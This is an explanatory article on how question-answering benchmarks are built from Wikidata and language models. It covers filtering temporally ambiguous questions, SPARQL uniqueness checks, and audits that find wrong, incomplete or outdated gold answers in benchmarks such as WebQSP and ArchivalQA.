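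Cattaneo and colleagues also check whether a question needs all of its clues by running the query without some of them. For example, one question is which instrument both Francis Lickerish and Yehonatan Geffen's child play. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so the clue about Geffen's child is unnecessary. The Volapük example would also fail this check. About 26% of the training questions have an unnecessary clue, but none of the 1,622 test questions do.

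The test questions also had to pass a check that involves the English wording. GPT-4o-mini received each question with its supporting facts and had to answer correctly twice. This can expose a mismatch like the one in the Mercury question, since a model given the facts would probably name the artist. Only eight of 1,630 questions failed in every wording. In a similar test on KGQAGen-10k, the larger GPT-4o missed about 8%, even after Zhang and colleagues allowed for differently worded answers. Some of those failures may be the model's mistakes.

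Finally, three people from outside the project rated 150 test questions for fluency, ambiguity and match with the query, with two raters per question. On each criterion, both raters found at most a minor problem in 92–93% of the questions, and they never both reported a serious problem with the same question. Both raters considered the match with the query perfect for only 73%. The sample overrepresents rare, complicated questions, so the figures for the whole test set may be better. The raters didn't check the questions against outside sources, so this audit can't catch false facts in Wikidata either.

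### One bad question removes the fact

When a model gets a question wrong, it may lack the fact or may fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to tell these cases apart. It has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Some give the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, while others are ordinary or multiple-choice questions. The questions also test facts in both directions, so "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" might be paired with "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

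The facts come from the text of Wikipedia articles, so there is no query to run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro selects the facts, then writes and refines the questions. To check each question, the program gives it to a language model that can use Google Search. If the model finds several answers or needs clarification, the program removes the fact and all its questions. This reduced about 5,000 candidate facts to 2,200, and a manual check then removed fewer than 2% of those.

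The rule is strict because Calderon and colleagues compare a model's answers to different questions about the same fact. If they dropped only the ambiguous questions, some facts would have no reverse question, and the two directions would no longer cover the same facts. But the rule favours distinctive facts. "Where was Tim Berners-Lee born?" has one answer, but the reverse question "Who was born in London?" has millions, so the fact is kept only if the reverse question includes enough detail to single him out.

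### Checks by people

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of Google benchmarks, one of which tests how well models use a search engine. Of the 1,884 questions in that search benchmark, 356 come from Google's knowledge base, the Knowledge Graph. Cheng and colleagues made these 356 by chaining common queries, such as the films an actor appeared in, and adding operations such as finding the earliest. One question is about the first film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, and the answer is *Grave of the Vampire*. The paper doesn't mention a language model wording these questions, so they are mainly useful here as an example of human checking.

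Three people rated each question independently. They used Google Search to confirm the answer, looked for other possible answers and judged whether the answer was likely to change within five years. The question stayed only if all three approved it on every point. Because the raters looked beyond the knowledge base, they could catch errors in it that a query would repeat.

They can also catch ambiguity. For another part of the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues made questions harder by replacing a name with a description from the Knowledge Graph. In their example, a question about John Lennon's birthplace becomes one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Ono has had three husbands, so the new question has more than one possible answer.

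Human checking takes a lot of work, and reviewers may reject most of what a model writes. In *WikiVQABench* (Shbita, Li and Gentile, 2026), a small IBM model wrote multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia images, and reviewers rejected 85.5% of the 2,369 they examined. They also rejected questions that anyone could answer from the picture alone, so this figure isn't an error rate. The model worked from captions and Wikidata facts without seeing the pictures, so a stronger system might do much better. Even some of the 344 questions that Shbita and colleagues kept have a long code from a medical subject index as the answer, which hardly anyone would ask for.

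### Fluent wording and its limits

In GTSQA, a second language model rewords the questions, often for the better. For example, it changes "the mother of the spouse of Ruprecht V of Nassau" to his "mother-in-law". In the audit, raters saw no problem with fluency 77% of the time and a major one 4% of the time. The wording gets worse as questions get more complicated. Raters saw no problem 96% of the time for questions that need a single fact, but only 58% of the time for those that combine a three-hop chain with another clue. Each of these two groups had just 12 questions.

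Rewording can also change a question's meaning. One sample question in Cattaneo and colleagues' paper is about a baseball film that Clarence Brown produced, but the reworded version is about one he directed. Brown did both on *Angels in the Outfield*, so the answer is still correct, but with another film the gold answer could have become wrong. The program rewords a question after running the query, so the query check doesn't cover the new wording.

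A question can be fluent even if nobody would ask it. For example, one GTSQA question is about a goalkeeper from the 1958 World Cup who died in a town in the Eastern Time Zone. The questions in KGQAGen-10k are also much longer than typical search queries. Most have 16 to 30 words, and nearly a third have more than 30.

Cattaneo and colleagues argue that their questions are nevertheless close to those people write. They trained two search systems on GTSQA and tested them on Mintaka, a benchmark written by people. The systems scored 79.7% and 85.8%, almost the same as after training on Mintaka itself (79.9% and 86.1%). However, GPT-5-mini scored 79.1% without any search, so the first system gained almost nothing from either kind of training, and the evidence for the argument comes mostly from the second system.

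### Does the writer favour its own family?

A language model that writes test questions may produce facts and phrasings that make the test easier for itself and related models. Cattaneo and colleagues warn that GTSQA may reflect some tendencies of the model that wrote its questions, but they don't measure the effect on scores.

GPT-4.1 wrote the questions in both KGQAGen-10k and GTSQA, and it has the best closed-book score on each. On KGQAGen-10k it scored 57%, ahead of GPT-4o with 54% and DeepSeek-Chat with 52%. On GTSQA it scored 34%, ahead of GPT-5-mini with 31% and Mistral Large with 24%. This is weak evidence that a benchmark favours the model that wrote it, because GPT-4.1 may know more than the others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on facts taken mostly from Wikidata and databases of researchers, and GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o there too, by 77% to 65%. A better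 test would have models from several companies write questions from the same facts, then check whether the ranking changes with the writer.

The risk is greater when one model does several jobs. In WikiProfile, Gemini 2.5 Pro both writes the questions and grades the answers, including those of Gemini models. A builder can also put its own model at a disadvantage, as Cheng and colleagues did by removing every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search.

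### Harder to reproduce

Anyone with the same Wikidata copy, queries and templates can reproduce a template benchmark exactly. A language model may choose different facts and write different questions on a second run, and its provider may have withdrawn it by then. WikiProfile also depends on what Google Search returned at the time. Cattaneo and colleagues have released their code, but they don't report how much two runs differ, so the size of this problem is unclear.

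Using a language model to write the questions matters mainly when somebody needs a new set, for example because the old one is in newer models' training data. If models score lower on the new set, its questions may just be harder. The choice matters little for the published questions, which anyone can reuse.

### Models writing from memory

How hard the questions are also depends on whether the model has stored facts to work from. Li wanted questions in seven tiers, from famous facts to very obscure ones, and first had GPT-5 write questions and answers from memory. The instructions specified how obscure the facts should be and varied the region and subject. About 82% of the questions still fell in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li requested. None of the 401 questions Li kept were in the three hardest tiers.

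Li concludes that a model can't reliably write questions about facts it hasn't learned. But the model may have learned many obscure facts that it doesn't recall when it has to generate a topic, and Li's experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce at least 95% of the WikiProfile facts when given the original context, but without extra reasoning, the models couldn't reliably recall 25–33% of them when answering ordinary questions.

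The finding doesn't directly apply to KGQAGen or GTSQA, where the model receives the facts and can write about things it doesn't know. Li also used outside sources for the harder tiers, mainly Wikidata and the databases of researchers. This made the questions hard enough but the answers less certain. Among the obscure Wikidata candidates that covered varied types of fact, roughly 33–46% failed a separate check against the web. Some of those facts may be true, since the web often has little about obscure subjects, but a builder can't safely use an unconfirmed answer as a gold answer.

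## How are questions with an unclear time found and removed?

A question that doesn't specify a time can have several correct, well-documented answers. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" has had many correct answers, and a benchmark that stores only one of them marks the others wrong.

Let *A*(*q*, *t*) be the set of right answers to question *q* if it is about time *t*. The question is temporally ambiguous over a period if it names no time and *A* changes within that period. Lauriola defines "time-sensitive" questions using nearly the same set, except that *t* is the time when somebody asks the question.

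Whether a question is ambiguous depends on the period considered. For "Who is the governor of California?", *A* stays the same from 2004 to 2010, when Arnold Schwarzenegger held the office, but changes five times between 1987 and 2023. Over a long enough period, almost any question becomes ambiguous. Lauriola's examples include the largest country in Europe, which might change in the distant future, and the cause of ulcers, which people linked to stress or spicy food until the 1980s. A benchmark builder therefore has to choose a period. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses about 20 years for roles and records in its instructions to a language model that marks ambiguous words in questions.

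A question can name a time without giving a date. Lauriola contrasts "Population Europe during WW2", which is limited to the war years, with "Who won WW2", which needs no date because it concerns a single event with a fixed outcome. Naming a time isn't always enough, since Europe's population changed during the war. A stricter test is whether the answer *A* stays the same throughout the time the question allows.

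### Changing states and repeated events

Temporally ambiguous questions come in two main kinds, and they need different repairs. These examples are from ArchivalQA, a benchmark made from old news articles:

| Question | Answer in one article | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| How many countries are in the World Trade Organization? | 142 | changing state |
| What was the unemployment rate in Jordan? | 20 percent | changing state |
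| What country agreed to normalize relations with the United States? | North Korea | repeated event |
| How many people were killed by a car bomb in Baghdad? | (not given) | repeated event |

Adding a date usually clarifies a question about a changing state, such as who holds an office or how many members an organization has, because the question has a right answer at almost every moment. A question about a repeated event has a right answer only for the times when the event happens, and it can happen more than once in a short time. "How many people were killed by a car bomb in Baghdad in 2006?" is ambiguous even with the year, and on some days that year the exact date wouldn't have been enough either. The builder then has to add another detail, such as the street or the target.

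Adding a date doesn't clarify a question that could refer to either of two events happening at the same time. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a dataset of questions about stories that has a separate category for this problem, "event ambiguity". In one story, the police identify a suspect by name but CNN, reporting on the same case, does not. Whether the suspect was identified then depends on whether the question is about the police or CNN.

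### The ArchivalQA filter

Wang, Jatowt and Yoshikawa (2022) dealt with this problem on a large scale in *ArchivalQA*, whose questions come from New York Times articles published between 1987 and 2007. Articles rarely repeat what their readers already know, such as which car bomb they are about, so questions made from them often leave out the time. A filter that judges the wording of a question can also be used on questions made from a knowledge base such as Wikidata.

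A language model wrote 6.4 million questions, and simpler filters for faults such as duplicates and unclear pronouns reduced these to about 2.9 million. During this filtering, a program used the article's date to replace relative dates with absolute ones. For example, "How many votes did President Clinton have in New Jersey last year?" became a question about 1996.

Wang and colleagues labelled 5,500 of the remaining questions by hand as temporally ambiguous or not, and trained three small language models to reproduce the labels. The best model, a version of Google's BERT, matched the hand labels on 81.82% of the test questions. It classified 1,823,880 of the 2.9 million questions (63%) as ambiguous, and Wang and colleagues removed them. A final filter for other faults left 532,444 questions in the published benchmark.

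The test set was probably small. Wang and colleagues set aside a tenth of their labelled data to test a similar classifier. A tenth here would be 550 questions, and classifying 450 of them correctly would give an accuracy of 81.82%. With a test set that small, the true accuracy could easily be three percentage points higher or lower.

A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of mistake. The classifier can miss an ambiguous question, which then stays in the benchmark, or remove a clear one, which only makes the benchmark smaller. Wang and colleagues don't report the two separately, but they give some evidence on the first. Ten annotators checked 10,000 questions that had passed the filter and found 806 (8.06%) temporally ambiguous.

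The real share was probably higher. The annotators saw each question next to the paragraph it came from, which supplies the missing time and makes the ambiguity easy to overlook. The published counts also list each bad question under only one fault. The final filter presumably removed some ambiguous questions, but the benchmark still includes "What country did President Bush send 30,000 troops to?", with the gold answer "Somalia". George H. W. Bush sent roughly that many troops to Somalia in 1992, and George W. Bush sent about as many additional troops to Iraq in 2007.

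These figures also give a rough estimate of how many clear questions the filter removed. If it was right on 81.82% of all 2.9 million questions, it made about 526,000 mistakes. About 86,000 of these would be ambiguous questions that it kept (8.06% of the 1.07 million kept). The other 440,000 would be clear questions that it removed, almost a quarter of all removed questions.

### What a good filter leaves behind

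Even a much better filter can leave many ambiguous questions if most candidates are ambiguous. Suppose 70% of 1,000,000 candidates are ambiguous, and the filter removes 90% of the ambiguous questions and wrongly removes 10% of the clear ones. That leaves 340,000 questions, of which 70,000 (about 21%) are ambiguous.

- Of the 700,000 ambiguous questions, the filter removes 630,000 and leaves 70,000.
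- Of the 300,000 clear questions, it removes 30,000 and leaves 270,000.

The finished set has 340,000 questions, of which 70,000 (20.6%) are ambiguous. In general, if a share *p* of the candidates is ambiguous, and the filter removes a share *c* of the ambiguous candidates and a share *d* of the others, the ambiguous share of the finished set is *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

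| Ambiguous at the start | Ambiguous questions caught | Clear questions dropped | Ambiguous afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 10% | 20.6% |
| 70% | 90% | 0% | 18.9% |
| 70% | 99% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 4.5% |

Removing more of the ambiguous questions improves the filtered set a lot, while keeping more of the clear ones barely improves it. A builder with plenty of candidates should therefore use a strict filter and accept losing some clear questions. Generating fewer ambiguous candidates also helps, for example by using templates that always include a date. Running the same classifier twice doesn't help, because it gives the same labels the second time.

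The ambiguous questions that remain lower the scores of even the best models. A model that has learned every relevant fact but gives the stored answer to only half of the ambiguous questions would score about 90% on the set in which 20.6% of questions are ambiguous. Its errors might then be mistaken for missing knowledge, although they come from flaws in the test.

### Comparing dated versions of a question

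Another approach is to test directly whether the answer changes over time. In *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2024) tried this on TempAmbiQA, a set of 8,162 questions they took from ArchivalQA and two other benchmarks and labelled by hand. They judged 3,879 ambiguous, such as "Who coaches the Carolina Panthers?", and 4,283 unambiguous, such as "What Olympic sport is also known as ice chess?"

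The method adds a year to the question and asks a language model for the answer. For the Panthers question, the program would start with "Who coaches the Carolina Panthers as of 2000?" and then ask the same for later years. The program labels the question ambiguous as soon as an answer differs from the first one, and unambiguous if none does. The years run from 1987 to 2007 for the ArchivalQA questions and from 2000 to 2024 for the others.

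Piryani and colleagues varied how many years the program checks. Accuracy was highest, at 66.5%, when the program checked only every tenth year and used Qwen-110B, the largest model they tried with this method. Labelling every question "unambiguous" would score 52.5%. Asking a model directly whether a question was ambiguous worked less well. GPT-4, given no examples, labelled almost every question ambiguous and was right 48% of the time.

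Used as a filter, the best version of the method would remove about 3,000 ambiguous questions and 1,900 clear ones. About 26% of the remaining questions would still be ambiguous, down from 47.5%. The method did worst on AmbigQA, a benchmark of real search queries. Its best accuracy there was 57.9%, compared with 54% for a small model that labeled every question unambiguous.

Checking more years catches more ambiguous questions but also flags more clear ones by mistake. With every year included, Qwen-110B caught 87% of the ambiguous questions instead of 78%, but 42% of the questions it flagged were clear, up from 38%. Each extra year is another chance for the model to make a mistake or to phrase the same answer so differently that the comparison doesn't recognize it. If each comparison has an independent 2% chance of such an error, making 24 comparisons will wrongly flag 38% of clear questions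 (1 − 0.98^24), while making two will wrongly flag 4%.

The method also depends on which facts the model has learned. If it has learned the name of only one Panthers coach, it may give that name for every year, and the method then wrongly treats the question as clear. The choice of years matters too, because an answer that last changed in 1995 is the same for every year from 2000 to 2024. Adding "as of" and a date doesn't suit every question. "Who bought Soap Opera Digest in 1989?" would then have two dates, and the Baghdad question would be about a running total of deaths instead of the deaths from one bomb.

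### Predicting whether an answer will change

Other classifiers identify questions whose answers might change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, trained one on questions people had asked a chatbot. Linguists labelled each question "evergreen", meaning that its answer stays the same, or "mutable". On a test set of 1,270 questions in seven languages, the classifier had an average F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1.

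Many of the classifier's mistakes involve superlatives. It wrongly treated the most popular social network as a fixed fact and the oldest currency as a changing one. It also treated "In which movies has Simu Liu acted?" as evergreen, although Liu is still acting. Pletenev and colleagues point out that questions about a dead person are evergreen, but the classifier needs to know whether the person has died. A builder who works from Wikidata can check this by querying for a date of death.

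The classifier labelled evergreen questions as mutable twice as often as it labelled mutable questions as evergreen. This is the better way for a filter to err, because most of its mistakes remove good questions instead of leaving bad ones in.

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts questions into twelve classes by how quickly their answers change, from "within an hour" to "never". A yes-or-no label would group an election result with a share price if both may change. With twelve classes, a builder could keep questions whose answers last for many years and drop the rest. The paper also marks questions for which the speed of change depends on the situation. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes often during the Games and not at all between them. Language models assigned the labels, and six graduate students who checked 240 questions found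 the labels for speed of change correct 76% of the time. That may be accurate enough for dropping the fastest-changing questions, but not for fine distinctions such as "a few years" versus "many years".

### Using the dates in the knowledge base

Someone who builds questions from Wikidata doesn't have to guess from the wording. A query can count how many different answers fit the time in the question. This one counts the governors of California in 2003:

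```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?governor) AS ?total) WHERE {
  wd:Q99 p:P6 ?term .                # a term as head of government of California
  ?term ps:P6 ?governor ;            # the person
        pq:P580 ?start .             # the start date
  OPTIONAL { ?term pq:P582 ?end . }  # the end date, if there is one
  FILTER (YEAR(?start) <= 2003 && (!BOUND(?end) || YEAR(?end) >= 2003))
  MINUS { ?term wikibase:rank wikibase:DeprecatedRank }
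}
```

With complete dates, the result for 2003 is 2, because Schwarzenegger replaced Gray Davis on 17 November 2003. So the program should not produce "Who was governor of California in 2003?" with only one gold answer. For 2004, the result is 1, so the question is safe. The yes-or-no question "Was Gray Davis governor of California in 2003?" is also fairly safe, although Davis was governor for only part of the year.

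Overlapping dates can mean that two answers were true at once, not that the answer changed. *Time in a Box* (Cai, Janowicz and colleagues, 2021), a paper on predicting missing facts, gives the example of Albert Einstein, who is listed as an employee of Leiden University from 1920 to 1946 and of Princeton University from 1933 to 1955. A question about his employer in 1940 has two right answers throughout the year, so a more exact date won't help. The program has to accept both or drop the question.

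Gruber and colleagues use a similar query to check that the descriptions of ComplexTempQA's unnamed events are unique. For the 1991 aviation accident with 223 deaths, it could look like this:

```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?event) AS ?total) WHERE {
  ?event wdt:P31 wd:Q744913 ;   # instance of: aviation accident
         wdt:P1120 223 ;        # number of deaths
         wdt:P585 ?date .       # date
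  FILTER (YEAR(?date) = 1991)
}
```

The description passes only if the total is 1. Gruber and colleagues list "temporal ambiguity based filtering" among the contributions of their 2024 paper, but this uniqueness check is the only such filter they describe.

The check covers the descriptions, not the finished questions. One of the paper's sample questions is "When did Tom Hanks win the Academy Awards for Best Actor?" Hanks won the award twice, for *Philadelphia* and *Forrest Gump*, so the question is about a repeated event but gives no date. The gold answer may list both dates, since the benchmark allows lists. If it lists only one, a query that counts the dates of his wins would have caught the problem.

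### Missing dates, missing events and coarse dates

These queries depend on the stored dates, and a missing date can make the program drop good questions or keep bad ones. A governor who is still in office has no end date, so the California query has to treat a missing end date as "until now", which Falquet and Aljalbout describe as the usual reading. But if an editor forgot to enter the end of Davis's term, the query counts him as governor in every later year, and the program drops good questions about Schwarzenegger. If Davis's start date is missing, the query skips him and finds only one governor for 2003, so the program keeps a bad question.

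Time-dependent facts in Wikidata often lack dates. In a sample of 1.66 million Wikidata facts, Cai and colleagues found that 56.2% of the time-dependent ones had no dates. This figure is probably too high, because they counted every fact with a given relation as time-dependent if any fact with that relation had a date.

For offices that only one person holds at a time, a builder can check the terms for gaps and overlaps. A gap between two governors means that a person or a date is missing, or that the office was vacant. Two long overlapping terms usually mean that an end date is missing. The builder can then skip the doubtful years. This check doesn't work for employers, awards or accidents, which can overlap or leave gaps even in perfect data.

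Missing events are harder to detect because the uniqueness check can't find a second event that has no entry, or whose entry lacks the number of deaths. For example, if another car bomb killed six people in 1993 but Wikidata doesn't record it, the query finds only the World Trade Center bombing. The risk is greatest for frequent events that get little coverage, such as car bombs in a war.

A description can also stop being unique. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) reports that Wikidata grew from 20 million facts in 2015 to 1.2 billion in 2023, and that a complete list can become incomplete as the world changes. ComplexTempQA describes some films only by two of their actors, without a year, so a new film with the same two actors would also fit the description. A builder can rerun the check before each release, but this doesn't update copies that people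 have already downloaded.

Imprecise dates cause a less obvious error. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build knowledge bases, notes that some dates are exact and others give only the month or year. Wikidata stores a date known only to the year as 1 January of that year, with a separate note on its precision. Suppose the entry gave only "2003" for both the end of Davis's term and the start of Schwarzenegger's. A query for March 2003 that ignored the note would treat both dates as 1 January and return Schwarzenegger as the only governor, eight months before he took office. The question would then pass the uniqueness check with the wrong gold answer.

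The program can avoid this by reading each date's precision and never asking about a shorter period. With dates known only to the year, it could ask about 2002 or 2004 but not about any part of 2003. Editors also record the earliest and latest possible dates for some uncertain dates, such as 428 and 427 BCE for Plato's birth. Falquet and Aljalbout stress that the true date lies within this range, so a program must not read the two dates as the start and end of something that lasted.

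### Dropping, dating or accepting several answers

A builder can deal with an ambiguous question in three ways. The simplest is to drop it, as Wang and colleagues did. They considered accepting several answers but thought it would be nearly impossible to find every right answer in two decades of news. They were also unsure how to compare systems that gave different right answers, since some of the events are much better known than others. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) describes another benchmark that drops such questions. It removed 321 of 2,000 questions taken from a set of search queries, or 16%, compared with 63% for ArchivalQA.

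Adding a date keeps the question and means it needs only one gold answer. This is easy for Wikidata facts that change over time, because the program can pick a date in the middle of a term, well away from any handover. TimeQA, a 2021 benchmark with 20,000 questions, uses this approach. One of its questions, quoted in *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), is "Who was the spouse of Anna Karina from 1968 to 1974?", and the answer is Pierre Fabre.

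A question with a vague date may still have more than one correct answer. Another TimeQA question is which position the Swedish general Carl Eric Almgren took after October 1969. The gold answer is "Chief of the Army", but any position he took later would also be correct. Dates also make questions harder, because a model may know that Davis and Schwarzenegger were both governors and still confuse their terms. This is useful in a test of knowledge about time, but a test of general knowledge would then mix knowing the facts with knowing their dates. Also, few people would put an exact date in a question about a governor unless they were interested in that day.

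Accepting several answers keeps the natural wording. For "Who was governor of California?", the program could accept all six people who held the office between 1987 and 2023. But then a model can pass by naming Schwarzenegger, who was famous before he went into politics, so the question doesn't test whether it knows the other five or who holds the office now. Requiring the full list would make the question much harder and penalize models for every gap in Wikidata.

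Adding a date to the question is usually the best choice for states that change over time and have good dates. For repeated events, a date helps only if the builder can be confident that no similar event happened at that time. Where records are poor, as with the car bombs in Baghdad, dropping the question is safer. Accepting several answers works best for short lists that are certain to be complete, such as Hanks's two awards.

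### Does dropping favour facts that never change?

If a builder drops every ambiguous question, the benchmark loses most undated questions about officeholders, prices, populations and records. The remaining questions are mainly about births, deaths, foundings, completed events and facts about nature, so the benchmark covers a narrower kind of knowledge. It can still be a good test. Pletenev and colleagues argue that question-answering benchmarks should ideally contain only evergreen questions, because their gold answers don't go out of date. They cite OpenAI's SimpleQA, whose builders had people check that the answers wouldn't change over time.

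Removing mutable questions also tends to raise scores. Pletenev and colleagues used their classifier to divide six existing benchmarks into evergreen and mutable questions, then tested a small Llama model on both groups without giving it any documents. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, the model correctly answered 39.9% of the evergreen questions and 34.4% of the mutable ones. On HotpotQA, which has multi-hop questions, it correctly answered 36.7% and 28.2%. The two scores were almost the same on SQuAD. Part of the gap may come from outdated gold answers rather than the model's lack of knowledge.

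The effect on the model's overall score depends on how many questions the builder drops. In Natural Questions, 18% of the questions are mutable, and dropping them would raise the score by about one point, from 38.9% to 39.9%. If 63% of the questions were dropped, as in ArchivalQA, the score would rise by about 3.5 points, given the same gap between scores on the dropped and kept questions.

Dropping these questions can also hide differences between models. Lauriola tested several models on RealtimeQA, a benchmark about current events. Qwen3-32B did 16.7 percentage points worse on questions that needed very recent information than on questions that weren't time-sensitive, while the difference for a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model was only 3.9 points. Even benchmarks designed around changing facts have few questions about them to lose. Lauriola used a language model to classify questions,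 and it labeled 51% of those in FreshQA and 56% of those in SituatedQA as evergreen, although it agreed with a human check only 82.5% of the time on this point.

Adding dates lets the benchmark keep its questions about governors and unemployment rates. A builder can also use Wikidata's start and end dates to separate changing facts from unchanging ones and report a score for each group. But a dated question such as "Who was governor of California in 2005?" has a fixed answer, so it doesn't test whether a model knows who governs California today. To test that, someone has to keep asking the undated question and update the gold answer whenever the governor changes.

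## How often are the gold answers wrong or out of date?

A question can make clear what time it refers to and still have a wrong gold answer. Before building KGQAGen-10k, Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 existing benchmarks for systems that look up answers in a knowledge base. They report that on average only 57% were correct.

### An audit of 16 benchmarks

Two annotators checked each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the gold answer was right, whether the question made sense and, if the benchmark supplied a SPARQL query, whether the query matched the question. The table shows half of the results, with 95% intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

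| Benchmark | Year | Questions checked | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBaseQA | 2019 | 60 | 98.7% | (see below) |
| KQA Pro | 2022 | 60 | 66.7% | 54–77% |
| WebQSP | 2016 | 100 | 52% | 42–62% |
| CWQ | 2018 | 300 | 49.3% | 44–55% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | 2025 | 60 | 45% | 33–58% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | 2017, 2019 | 60 | 38.3% | 27–51% |
| GrailQA | 2020 | 60 | 30% | 20–43% |
| MetaQA | 2018 | 60 | 20% | 12–32% |

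WebQSP and CWQ matter most because about 30 systems published between 2023 and 2025 reported scores on one or both. WebQSP adds a query to each question in WebQuestions, and CWQ adds conditions to WebQSP's questions to make them harder, so mistakes in WebQSP can carry over to CWQ. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same problem in other benchmarks, whose builders copy old labels along with their errors.

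Zhang and colleagues divide the bad gold answers into wrong, incomplete and outdated ones:

- **Wrong:** WebQSP gives 1984 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA. He made his debut that year and returned in 1995.
- **Incomplete:** GraphQuestions lists only the lion as a supporter of the British coat of arms, so a model that answers "the unicorn" gets no credit.
- **Outdated:** WebQSP names Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, but he left office in 2016.

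They also rejected questions that would be unusable with any gold answer. WebQSP includes "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?", and its question about "the book" by Charles Darwin lists 153 gold answers, only 94 of them distinct. The 52% for WebQSP is therefore the share of usable questions, and the share with a correct stored answer may be higher. The paper gives examples of each fault but doesn't say how many of the errors were due to age, even though the benchmarks were up to nine years old.

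FreeBaseQA's gold answers were much more accurate than those of the other benchmarks. Its questions are trivia that people had already written, and annotators checked whether they matched Freebase. But the questions are easy, and GPT-4o answered 90.4% of them from memory, so the benchmark can't be used to tell strong models apart.

### How far to trust these percentages

A sample of 60 questions is enough to show that a benchmark has a serious problem, but too small to measure it precisely. If 18 of 60 sampled GrailQA questions are correct, the share in the whole benchmark could plausibly be from 20% to 43%. The samples are also too small to establish whether GrailQA is worse than LC-QuAD or WebQSP is better than CWQ.

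The paper's numbers are also inconsistent in places. The full table has 15 rows because it combines the two versions of LC-QuAD. The average of those rows is 55.9%, not 57%, and counting every question equally gives about 54%. MetaQA's figure is 20% in the table and 25% in the text. According to the text, more than half of the benchmarks are below 60%, but only seven of the 15 rows are. FreeBaseQA's 98.67% can't come from 60 questions, since 59 correct answers would be 98.33%. These errors are small compared with the problem the audit found, but they make the exact average unreliable.

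The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the auditors. Zhang and colleagues reject a CWQ question about the husband of the author of *Notes from My Travels* because they say the book doesn't exist, but it does, and Angelina Jolie wrote it. They reject a GrailQA question partly because they say no standard time zone is 12.75 hours ahead of UTC, but the Chatham Islands in New Zealand use that offset. Both questions are so garbled that they probably deserved rejection anyway. Other verdicts depend on how strict the auditor is. For "What is measured in Scoville units?", the gold answer is "pungency", and the objection is that "spiciness" would also be right. A more lenient auditor would accept the question and leave the synonym to whoever grades the answers.

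### Newer benchmarks with fewer errors

Using the same procedure, Zhang and colleagues found 289 of 300 questions from KGQAGen-10k correct (96.3%, with an interval of about 94% to 98%). The difference from WebQSP is far too large to be chance, but the comparison favours the newer benchmark. Its own builders judged it, and they did so soon after generating it from a 2025 copy of Wikidata, so its answers had little time to go out of date, while WebQSP's were nine years old. The SPARQL check that each question had to pass probably explains part of the improvement, but the audit can't show how much.

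People can reach a similar or lower error rate without a knowledge base, but it takes much more labour. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) describes a benchmark of 9,045 questions that ask for lists, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. Its 44 annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables, and a second person checked each one. The checkers approved 39% of the drafts unchanged, rejected 10%, and sent 51% back for corrections, mostly to the wording. They flagged inaccurate data in 768 drafts and missing list items in 532, so careful human writers also make many factual mistakes before review.

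In a final audit of 481 questions, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found eight errors, or 1.7%, with an interval of 0.8% to 3.2%. Most came from ambiguous wording. However, the auditors compared each answer only with the Wikipedia table it came from. If the table leaves out a song, the gold answer does too, and the auditors still mark that answer correct. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge this limitation.

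The 1.7% mainly measures how accurately people copied and filtered the tables, so it is not directly comparable with the 48% of faulty questions in WebQSP, where Zhang and colleagues checked whether the answer was true today. A program that copies facts from Wikidata would do very well on the first kind of audit, even if many of the facts were false.

### Errors in Wikidata itself

Li checked Wikidata answers against other sources while building Incompressible Knowledge Probes, the test with seven tiers of increasingly obscure facts. Li reports auditing 557 questions, all in the three hardest tiers, but the paper's breakdown lists only 341 Wikidata questions in those tiers and 557 across all seven. Li corrected four answers, reworded 64 questions and replaced 51. These 119 changes affected 21% or 35% of the audited questions, depending on which total is right.

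Few of these changes corrected false facts, but some facts were plainly wrong. Wikidata listed 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College in Pakistan, while Wikipedia had 2017. Wikidata credited Alberto Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* to the foundry that cast it. It also still listed Los Gatos as the headquarters of the streaming company Roku, which had moved to San Jose in 2019.

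Ambiguous names were the most common problem. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to the town in Connecticut or several other places, and dozens of paintings are titled *Madonna and Child*. Wikidata has a separate ID for each, but a program loses that information when it puts only the name in the question. Li fixed such questions by adding another stored fact, such as the state or the painting's year.

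Some questions have no neutral answer. Wikidata listed Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine, and Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam. China and the Philippines also claim the cay, so a benchmark that accepts only "Vietnam" tests whether a model's answer matches one side's claim. Li suggests dropping such questions or at least stating which answer the benchmark accepts.

The program that generates the benchmark can also introduce errors. For the George Eastman Museum, Wikidata correctly listed 1947 as the founding year, but the program picked up 1905, the date of the building. Rerunning the query finds this kind of mistake.

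How often a stored fact survived a check against the web depended heavily on the type of fact. These are the rates for obscure entities:

| Fact | Confirmed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | none found |
| Founding year | about 95% | program reads the wrong date |
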